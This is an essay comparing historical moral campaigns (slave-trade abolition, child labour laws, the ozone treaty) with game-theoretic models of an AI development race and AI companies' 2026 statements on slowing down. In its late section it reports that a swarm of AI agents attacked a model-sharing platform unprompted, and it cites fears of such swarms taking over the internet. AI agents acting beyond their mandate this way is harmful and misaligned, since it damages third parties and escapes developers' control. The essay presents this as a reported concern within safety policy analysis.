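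In *Econocide* (1977), Drescher argued that abolition came when British slavery was at the height of its potential. He used overseas trade figures, which Williams had also relied on. Britain's trade with the West Indies rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century, and its share of all British trade peaked in the early 1800s. The long decline began well after Parliament had cut off the supply of African labour. According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806. Both shares were rising.

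These figures seriously weaken Williams's account of 1807, but they don't explain why so many people at the time believed the islands were in decline. The New York Review of Books suggests these people may have been thinking of older colonies such as Barbados rather than the rich new ones.

A more modest version of Williams's argument has lasted better. Gavin Wright (2020), in *Tawney Lecture 2019*, accepts that slavery was still highly profitable for slave owners, but argues that British industry no longer needed it. After 1815, manufacturers found customers worldwide, and long-distance trade became safer and cheaper. The abolitionists therefore had to defeat a rich industry, but not British business as a whole.

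### What Britain gave up

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that ending the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Their estimate includes the effects of freeing the slaves in Britain's colonies.

| Source of loss | Percentage of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Slave trade and supplies for slave traders | 0.55 |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
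| Higher sugar prices for consumers | 0.24 |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |

The items add up to 1.95 percent, slightly more than Kaufmann and Pape's total of 1.8 percent. About three-quarters of the sum is business that British firms lost, so the estimate depends on what those firms would otherwise have earned. Merchants and sailors who left one trade could find work in another, so the true cost may have been lower. Even half of 1.8 percent would be about four times the average of 0.23 percent of national income that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly of disease.

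At least some supporters of abolition knew it would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. The compensation for slave owners in 1833 was projected to require a 4 percent rise in taxes for ten years. That year almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, and signatures in favour outnumbered those against by more than 250 to one. The cutlers are better evidence of a moral preference than the 1833 signatories, because signing a petition costs nothing in itself and the cutlers expected to lose business.

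The ban of 1807 applied to all British merchants, so none of them had to fear that a British rival would continue the trade, but it did not apply to foreigners. Slavers could usually escape the Royal Navy by sailing under another country's flag, and between 1811 and 1850 ships still carried about 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic every decade. Britain spent the sixty years after the ban trying to extend it to everyone, bribing some governments and coercing others. In *Slave Trade on Trial*, Martinez considers the resulting treaties, which international and national courts enforced, central to this effort.

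Around 1850, at the peak of Britain's campaign against the slave trade, over 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet was hunting slave ships, according to research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. Gwee and Tan also studied Parliament's votes on whether to end the patrols, and found that members voted to keep them mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

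How much the campaign achieved depends on whether it is judged by ending the slave trade or by shrinking it beforehand. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eventually eliminating about 80 percent of the trade, because British pressure led Brazil in 1850 and Cuba in 1867 to enforce their own bans. The historian David Eltis estimated that British pressure kept about 290,000 people from being shipped, while slavers took some 2.25 million to the Americas between 1811 and 1860. By his estimate, Britain reduced the trade by only about a ninth while it lasted. The trade stopped when the countries that bought slaves closed their ports, and Britain could force them to do so only because no other country had a comparable navy.

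### Compensation and cotton

Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 5 percent of national income, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. A research project described in University College London's submission to REF 2021, a review of British universities, documented awards to 46,000 owners. The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* explains that enslaved people over six had to keep working without pay as "apprentices" until 1838. The government finished paying off the debt from this compensation in 2015.

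Marginal Revolution defends the payment to slave owners as the only practical and peaceful way to free the slaves, and as proof that taxpayers would make a sacrifice for them. Even if that is right, the payment can still count against the idea that morals defeated profit, because Parliament bought the owners out.

Britons also kept buying what slaves produced elsewhere. *Emancipation and Empire* (Beckert, 2004) reports that by the late 1850s the United States supplied 77 percent of the 800 million pounds of cotton that Britain used each year, and slaves grew most of it. Between a fifth and a quarter of people in England were thought to depend on the cotton industry for their living. A mill owner who refused slave-grown cotton would have struggled to find enough of any other kind. The American Civil War later had roughly the effect that a national boycott would have had. Cotton imports from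 the United States fell by 96 percent, and by early 1863 more than 500,000 people in Lancashire, a quarter of its inhabitants, were receiving public assistance.

Sugar is a more revealing case because Parliament had a binding rule and gave it up. Higher duties on foreign sugar had kept slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil largely out of Britain. They cost consumers more than £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846, when Parliament equalised the duties and Britons began to buy the cheaper sugar. The duties had also protected West Indian planters, and many who voted against them wanted free trade in everything. But members of Parliament knew that the cheaper sugar was grown by slaves, so there was a limit to what they were willing to have Britain pay to keep it out.

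Self-interest also played some part in abolition. In *Gunboat Abolitionism*, Blackburn writes that Parliament knew in 1807 that the American Congress would probably end slave imports the following year, and did not want the Americans to get the moral credit. Slaves in Barbados, Demerara and Jamaica rebelled between 1816 and 1832, and abolitionists warned Parliament that more revolts would follow if it did nothing. The historian Gelien Matthews emphasises these revolts in *Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries*, a *History Today* discussion with Walvin and Radburn. Radburn adds that Britain later used abolition as cover for colonising Africa.

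Even the moral motive had less to do with concern for Africans than one might expect. Kaufmann and Pape found that the core abolitionists were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as one of several evils for which God would punish the nation. The three largest Dissenting churches included only about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807 and 6 percent in the mid-1830s. But the two main parties were closely matched, and in 1832 the Dissenters and their allies gave the Whigs their decisive margin and could demand emancipation in return. Most Britons had thought slavery immoral since at least the mid-eighteenth century without doing anything about it. The historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* describes the same gap between horror at the slave trade and readiness to act.

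Economic decline therefore doesn't explain abolition, and moral conviction seems to be the only plausible explanation left. But conviction prevailed with the help of a lucky balance between political parties, a large payment to slave owners and the world's strongest navy, and Britain still bought cotton grown by slaves.

### Child labour

Britain restricted children's factory work in the same year it voted to end slavery, and the potters of Staffordshire later asked for similar limits. Economic historians doubt that such laws caused most of the decline in child labour. Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that new machinery and rising family incomes were already reducing child labour in British textile mills, and that the Factory Acts mainly sped up the change. Carolyn Moehling (1999) studied American states that set a minimum age of 14 for factory work between 1880 and 1910. If the laws had mattered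 much, employment should have fallen more among children just under the limit than among those just over it, and more in states with a law than in states without one. She found little evidence of this pattern.

Income affects child labour in poor countries today. Child labour in Vietnam fell by nearly 30 percent between 1993 and 1997. Eric Edmonds (2005) calculated that rising living standards could explain about 80 percent of the decline in households that escaped poverty in those years. In India, by contrast, Prashant Bharadwaj and colleagues found that a 1986 ban seems to have increased child labour. Employers who risked a fine paid children less, and families who depended on the money sent more of their children to work.

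A model that Kaushik Basu and Pham Hoang Van published in 1998 shows why a ban on child labour can succeed in one place and do harm in another. Suppose a family needs 10 a day, and parents send their children to work only if the adults earn less than that. When children work, labour is plentiful and employers pay adults 8, so every family needs its children's wages. When no children work, labour is scarce and adults earn 11, so no family needs its children's wages. Either situation can last indefinitely. In the first situation, all parents would vote for a ban, but a family that kept its own children at home without one would go short, so competition between families overrides what the parents want. Once a ban has raised adult wages to 11, hardly anyone has a reason to break it.

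If the town were poorer, and adults would earn only 9 even with no children working, a ban would leave each family 1 short of what it needs, and parents would either break the law or go hungry. The economy would have to grow before a ban could work. This may partly explain why child labour laws look so ineffective in the historical studies. Governments tend to pass and enforce them once incomes have risen enough for most families to do without their children's wages.

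Child labour is still common. The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimated that 138 million children were in child labour in 2024, down from 246 million in 2000. About three-fifths of them work in agriculture, often for their own families, where factory inspections do not reach them.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the limits to a near-total ban. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the substances it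 originally covered.

Moral preferences faced less economic pressure in the case of the Montreal Protocol than in the case of slavery. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, Americans would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, so by these figures the country was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

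DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could develop substitutes, but they would cost more, and few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. A company that stopped making CFCs alone would have lost sales to competitors. DuPont had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it publicly supported international limits, and a binding rule gave its substitutes a market.

Factories might also have moved to countries that stayed out of the treaty, so members may not trade CFCs with non-members or buy products from them that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these restrictions sustained the treaty. The more countries join, the more export customers a country loses by staying out, and once most large markets are members, it loses nearly all of them. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid their additional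 costs. China and India joined soon afterwards.

Cheating did occur. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within a few years emissions had fallen again. Air-monitoring stations could detect the gas, so nobody had to rely on what producers said.

### Rules without a state

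Binding rules can come from communities as well as governments. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes communities that protected a shared pasture, fishery or water supply for long periods by making their own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who caught offenders kept half of the fine.

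In the early 1970s, fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, fought over the best places to fish. They then made a list of fishing spots and drew lots for them each September. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The system needed hardly any policing, because a man whose turn it was at a good spot would notice if someone else was there.

Ostrom compared such successes with communities that had failed and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. It is clear who may use the resource. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people they affect can help change them. Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves. Penalties start small and rise for repeated offences, and there is a cheap way to settle disputes. The government lets users organise, and where the resource is large, small groups operate within bigger ones.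 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found that the evidence mostly supported these conditions.

Ostrom's conditions include a penalty that falls only on the person who breaks the agreement. The farmers on Alexander's lake lacked such a penalty for Mike. Most competing firms cannot meet her first condition, a clear limit on who can take part, because new firms can enter the market and ignore what the existing ones agreed. If the existing firms could keep new ones out, they would be a cartel and could raise prices too. Ostrom's communities were also protecting their own livelihoods. Her conditions give no say to outsiders, such as people downstream of an irrigation system who receive less water.

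### What shoppers will pay for

The abolitionists also tried to work through the market. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that several hundred thousand Britons gave up sugar from the West Indies in 1791 and 1792. Many were women, who could not vote but decided what their households ate. The slave trade continued for another fifteen years, until Parliament banned it.

*Markets and Moral Formation* (McRorie, 2026) reviews research on reputation and competition and concludes that both support good conduct among sellers when buyers care about it, can observe it and can take their business elsewhere. A fair-trade label helps buyers observe conduct by promising that growers received a minimum price. It is hard to learn from surveys whether buyers care enough to pay for good conduct, since people like to seem generous.

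Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira (2015) tested the effect of a fair-trade label on real purchases in 26 stores of an American supermarket chain. They put the label on the two best-selling bulk coffees in some weeks and a label with no ethical message in others. Sales were almost 10 percent higher with the fair-trade label. When the researchers then raised prices, sales of the more expensive coffee stayed steady after an 8 percent increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30 percent after a 9 percent increase. At that higher price, revenue from the cheaper coffee would be about 24 percent lower (1.09 × 0.70 ≈ 0.76).

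Some shoppers clearly act on a moral preference, and there are enough of them to support a market for ethical coffee but not to change the whole trade. The experiment probably understates how much people care, because each shopper decided alone, as buyers of caged eggs do.

Competition can also use up the fair-trade premium before it reaches the growers. Alain de Janvry, Craig McIntosh and Elisabeth Sadoulet studied coffee cooperatives in Guatemala and found that too many growers sought certification. Buyers wanted only part of this coffee on fair-trade terms, so growers had to sell the rest at the ordinary price and gained very little on average after paying for certification.

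### Selling shares or voting them

Investors who dislike what a company does can sell their shares or use them to vote for a change. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared the two in *Exit versus Voice* (2022), a theoretical paper, and found that voting is usually more effective in a competitive economy.

Suppose a company with a million equal shareholders could install a filter that costs $10 million and spares its neighbours $15 million worth of harm. If one shareholder sells in protest, someone who doesn't mind the pollution buys her share, probably at almost the same price, and the company keeps polluting. Her sale matters only if so many others sell that the company's market value falls by more than the filter would cost. The replacement argument is therefore nearly true for a small investor.

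Now suppose the shareholders vote on the filter. Her share of the cost would be $10, a millionth of the total. The neighbours would gain $15 million and the other shareholders would lose about $10 million, so other people would gain about $5 million overall. If she values a dollar to a stranger at only a hundredth of a cent, that gain is worth $500 to her, and she votes for the filter. She has no reason to hold back in case others don't join her, because her vote costs her $10 only if it decides the outcome. She would vote against a filter that cost more than the harm it prevented.

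A shareholder vote resembles the test for override because the result binds everyone who votes and each voter bears a share of the cost. It works best when people hold small stakes in many companies. An owner with his whole fortune in one factory would pay much of the cost and might well vote no. The vote also does not bind private or foreign rivals, which can still undercut a company that installs the filter. Customers and workers, who may bear some of the cost, have no vote unless they own shares.

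Shareholders' votes depend on how many shares they own, and the richest tenth of Americans own roughly nine-tenths of American households' shares. Most small investors hold their shares through funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have the dominant stakes in about 40 percent of listed American companies, and in nearly 90 percent of the largest ones. A few executives at these firms can therefore influence how a large part of American business treats moral questions.

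The philosopher Waheed Hussain argued in 2012 that even ordinary consumers can act like vigilantes when they use their purchases to impose social change. In his view, citizens should settle such matters through a democratic process in which rich and poor count equally. The danger is greater with investors, because everyone shops but far fewer people own many shares. It is greatest on divisive questions, because a company can sell both red and blue shoes but cannot credibly campaign both for and against gun control. The investors with the most money will therefore tend to decide which side it takes.

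Christian Barry and Kate MacDonald have replied that market pressure can make up for political failures. The women who refused slave-grown sugar had no other way to influence the law, and the slaves had none at all. That defence works for people whom the political system excludes, but much less well for fund managers, who could already make themselves heard.

### What the successes have in common

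The abolition of slavery, the ozone treaty and the child labour laws that lasted all took the form of binding rules. In each case, abolitionists' pamphlets, factory inspectors' reports or measurements over Antarctica also made the harm visible to people who could vote or govern, even if they lived far from it.

In these cases, regulators had fairly few actors to police or could find them easily. Planters had to register their slaves, a small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and textile mills were hard to hide. Laws have achieved less where many people can break them in private, as on family farms. Slave ships were a partial exception, and Britain took sixty years to stop them.

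Those who could have blocked the change could also afford it. British slave owners received compensation, DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, and child labour laws came when many families could already live on adult wages. Affordability seems to have mattered in Britain, where the same public that paid £20 million for emancipation accepted slave-grown American cotton, which it could not easily have done without. But Parliament also had no power to free slaves in Georgia, so cost was not the only difference.

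These well-known successes are a biased sample, because campaigns that failed rarely become textbook examples, and some of them may have had the same features. American campaigners against alcohol could point to a visible harm and won a constitutional amendment, but the ban lasted only from 1920 to 1933, because millions of people wanted to drink and thousands were willing to supply them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was meant to cut greenhouse gases as Montreal had cut CFCs, but it had no comparable trade penalties, and cutting emissions was far more expensive. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. These failures fit the pattern, but each lacked more than one of the features, so they don't show which ones are necessary.

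Kaufmann and Pape chose to study Britain's campaign against the slave trade because it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They looked for other cases in which a country had knowingly paid so much to help foreigners and found none that clearly qualified.

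## What do models of an AI race predict?

Many AI researchers most fear losing control of a system more capable than people. Unlike the harms of slavery and CFCs when people campaigned against them, this has not happened, so there is no record of how companies behave when it is near. Researchers have therefore built mathematical models of the race.

Most of the models assume that a developer that spends more on safety moves more slowly, because testing takes time, staff and computing power that could have gone into improving the product. They also assume that the first developer to succeed takes most of the reward, and that an accident harms everyone, including developers that were careful. Each developer therefore gets the full benefit of moving faster but bears only part of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a commercial example, in which a company that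 delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

### Choosing a level of safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave an early formal statement of the problem. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

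score = *c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team may have high enmity out of spite or because it sincerely believes its rivals would misuse AI. A moral conviction can therefore lead it to take more risk.

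In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, so each wants only to maximize its own chance of building a safe AI. Their capabilities lie between 0 and 2, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 percent chance of building a safe AI. If one reduces its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning the race rises to about 55 percent, but one in ten of its wins ends in disaster, so its chance of building a safe AI falls to 49.4 percent. Neither team therefore cuts its safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

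Now suppose both teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the stronger team chooses complete safety, it scores 0.5, and the weaker team can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. A 70 percent chance of success is better than certain defeat. The stronger team must therefore cut its own safety level to 0.3, where the weaker team could match its score only by dropping every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster. The stronger team then wins, with a 70 percent risk of disaster. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the risk is 42 percent.

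If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 percent. A weak team knows it will win only if its rival is even weaker, so it has little to lose by cutting safety. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to this example and three variations.

| Risk of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
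| Two teams, enmity 0.1, capability up to 2 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, capability up to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

With an enmity of 0.1, a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, and the teams take far less risk. When capabilities vary less, as in the last row, cutting safety has more effect on who wins, so the risk rises. More teams usually increase the risk, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless. But if, for example, enmity is 0.5, capabilities go up to 6 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

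Information is dangerous in this model because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety that a team without that information lacks. The teams also choose only once, so they cannot use what they know to reward a rival for being careful or punish it for rushing.

The outcome would pass the test for override if only the teams voted. Before learning which was stronger, both would vote for a binding rule requiring complete safety, though for selfish reasons. In the first example with full information, the rule would raise each team's average chance of success from 29 percent to 50 percent.

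### When restraint becomes rational

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* what would make it rational for companies to be careful. All three worked at OpenAI, one of the companies in the race. They considered cooperation only on safety, with companies still competing on everything else.

Suppose a company's profit depends as follows on its own conduct and its rival's.

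| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company is careless | 12 | 5 |

Carelessness pays more whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose customers or courts punish companies that exploit a careful rival, so that doing so earns 8 instead of 12. If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful pays when

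10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*)

or when *p* is more than 60 percent. The company no longer needs a conscience to be careful, but it does need to trust its rival.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each changes one number in this inequality. Greater trust raises *p*. Larger shared gains from care raise the 10, and lower exposure to a careless rival raises the 2. A smaller advantage from betraying a careful rival lowers the 8, and a worse result when everyone is careless lowers the 5. If the company earned 4 instead of 2 against a careless rival, it would need to be only about 33 percent confident that its rival will be careful. Repeated dealings also help, because they give companies time to build trust.

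### What the newer models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, somebody always builds the AI. Several models from 2025 and 2026 address whether rivals would slow down or stop. Their conclusions seem to conflict, but a small example can reconcile some of them. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and a disaster means a loss of 90 for everyone. Any attempt to build the AI carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, and if two companies race, each has an even chance of winning.

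| | Rival builds | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | −14 | −10 |
| Company pauses | −18 | 0 |

If the rival builds, the company does better by building too, because the danger is the same either way and building gives it a chance at the prize. This is the replacement argument, and it holds as long as the rival will go ahead. But if the rival pauses, the company does better by pausing too. As with the doctors prescribing painkillers, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, so both can end up in a race that each expects to leave it worse off.

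*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a race of this kind among firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the paper's model, firms race for AGI when the market is above a certain size, even though achieving it has a negative expected value. This could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and call for regulation while investing billions in development, according to an article from the university where two of the researchers work (UChicago Harris, 2026). The paper also finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk.

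*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which rivals deploy AI despite an expected loss, and concludes that this region widens as the potential disaster gets worse. Similarly, if a disaster in the example caused a loss of 900 instead of 90, racing would be worth −176 and letting the rival race alone would be worth −180, so racing would still be better by 4.

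The worse the potential disaster, the easier a joint pause is to keep. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates that if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, nobody gains by breaking a joint pause once the risk of disaster exceeds 10 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rival states. It also describes a case in which the leading state pauses because it fears a disaster, while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

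*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 4 percent a year if they raced and by 2 percent if they kept pace with safety research. Both would then be better off keeping pace forever if racing carried an effective disaster risk of more than 2 percent a year, but either might still gain by racing alone. The paper finds that only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk. The firms care only about profit, so restraint in the model requires neither moral preferences nor a government.

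Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, ignorance mostly made the teams safer. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. Openness is therefore more likely to help when developers can check on each other early and adjust than when they learn of a close rival just before the race ends.

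Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the danger comes from competition. In the model, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when they compete, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, but would take 69 months, with a 4 percent chance, under a common rule that served their joint interest.

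Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies chose that pace, so these figures are not forecasts. The more useful result is how the model divides the extra risk between two causes. On Alexander's lake, the externality alone caused the harm. Here, the companies race partly because each ignores the danger to the others and partly because each wants the prize. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the extra risk, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Both shares are averages, because the result depends on which cause is removed first.

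In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule binding all three companies, because its rivals slow down only partly. More safety work is also a poor substitute for slowing down. If every company devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the assumed share, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 percent to about 54 percent.

### Do the assumptions hold?

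*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a developer's AI system and pay more for a safer one because failures cost them money. Competition among these companies generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. But the model leaves out catastrophic risk, and buyers have less reason to pay for protection against harm that falls mostly on other people. Gan points out that slowing AI development improves safety only if safety research advances enough in the meantime, because otherwise the world spends longer exposed to dangerous systems.

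Being first may matter less than the models assume. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that late entrants often do better, because they can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes. The race may also have no end point, so that companies must keep defending their lead. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks. In a model of rival states in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state wants only to be more capable than the other, and safety falls to the minimum. That result follows almost directly from the assumption that the states don't care about the disaster.

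The assumption that developers do not bear the full cost of their accidents is more plausible. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also gain by being early, avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make them pay for failures. These pressures are weaker for AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the largest accidents could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many AI companies probably see falling behind rivals as a greater threat to their survival than liability for a rare catastrophe. It suggests making insurance compulsory so that insurers would require minimum precautions.

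Developers also disagree about the risk. In the example above, a company that put the risk of disaster at 5 percent instead of 20 would expect to gain by breaking a joint pause. Its more worried rival might then race too. If so, competition would override the rival's preference for stopping, while the first company would be acting on its own estimate. More trust would not help unless the companies also agreed about the risk.

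### Signs of a real race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 online participants played companies racing in pairs. In each round, a player moved one step by developing safely or one and a half steps by developing unsafely. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played unsafely might lose everything. The maximum chance of that loss was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

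Neither hypothesis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance was supported. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, they found that players tended to be unsafe after their opponent had been. When a player had just played safe and the race was level, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90 percent. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead.

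One would expect this result if rivalry makes people careless, but the experiment is weak evidence that rivalry overrides anyone's morals. Every player had a rival, so there was no comparison with people developing alone. Players who took risks endangered only themselves. Leaving aside the risk and the prize, two unsafe players earned twice as much per round as two safe ones, so they had less reason to want a rule against unsafe play.

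Real developers would fit Armstrong and colleagues' model if they cut tests when a rival came close and restored them when their lead grew. Researchers could not confirm this from release dates alone, because better tools also shorten testing. They would need internal records of the tests that companies planned and then dropped. A developer that slowed down alone should also lose customers, staff or investors to its rivals. If it didn't, slowing down would hurt a developer less than the models assume.

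A developer's response to a rival's pause would be especially informative about why it races. A developer that races only because it expects others to race should slow down when they slow down. One that keeps going may be in a prisoner's dilemma, or may think the danger too small to be worth the delay. Distinguishing these two explanations would require knowing whether the developer would accept a binding rule that slowed everyone, itself included.

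## What have AI developers done under competitive pressure?

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". These companies are frontier developers, meaning that they build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow their own industry down, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day, the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

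The signatories acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Staffordshire potters said much the same about child labour. But a company can also blame its rivals for a choice it would have made anyway, so to judge this explanation we need to know which binding rules these developers would accept and what they have given up without being required to.

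### Which rules would developers accept?

Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories wanted tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Someone could therefore sign the letter and still oppose slowing down now. The signatories were not rebelling against their employers either, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

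In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

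Altman agreed with Amodei's call for a slower AI race the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, also backed Amodei. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

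Supporting slower AI development commits a company to little until someone specifies the pace. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic had said it would back a pause only if well-funded developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said that week that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would set conditions like these, but so would a company that preferred not to stop and expected the conditions never to be met.

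In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns rivals. Mowshowitz's reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, urges him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. That question is close to the test for override, and Amodei's other two reasons suggest that he would answer no. Competition is therefore probably not overriding a wish to stop in his case, though it may be overriding a wish to go more slowly.

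His proposals give some idea of how much more slowly. The table is based on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese summary of the November essay.

| | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new frontier model helps to build more capable ones | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
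| Outside evaluators | Anthropic admits them voluntarily | Every frontier developer must admit them |
| Power to stop unsafe training | Anthropic decides for itself | A public authority can order a halt |

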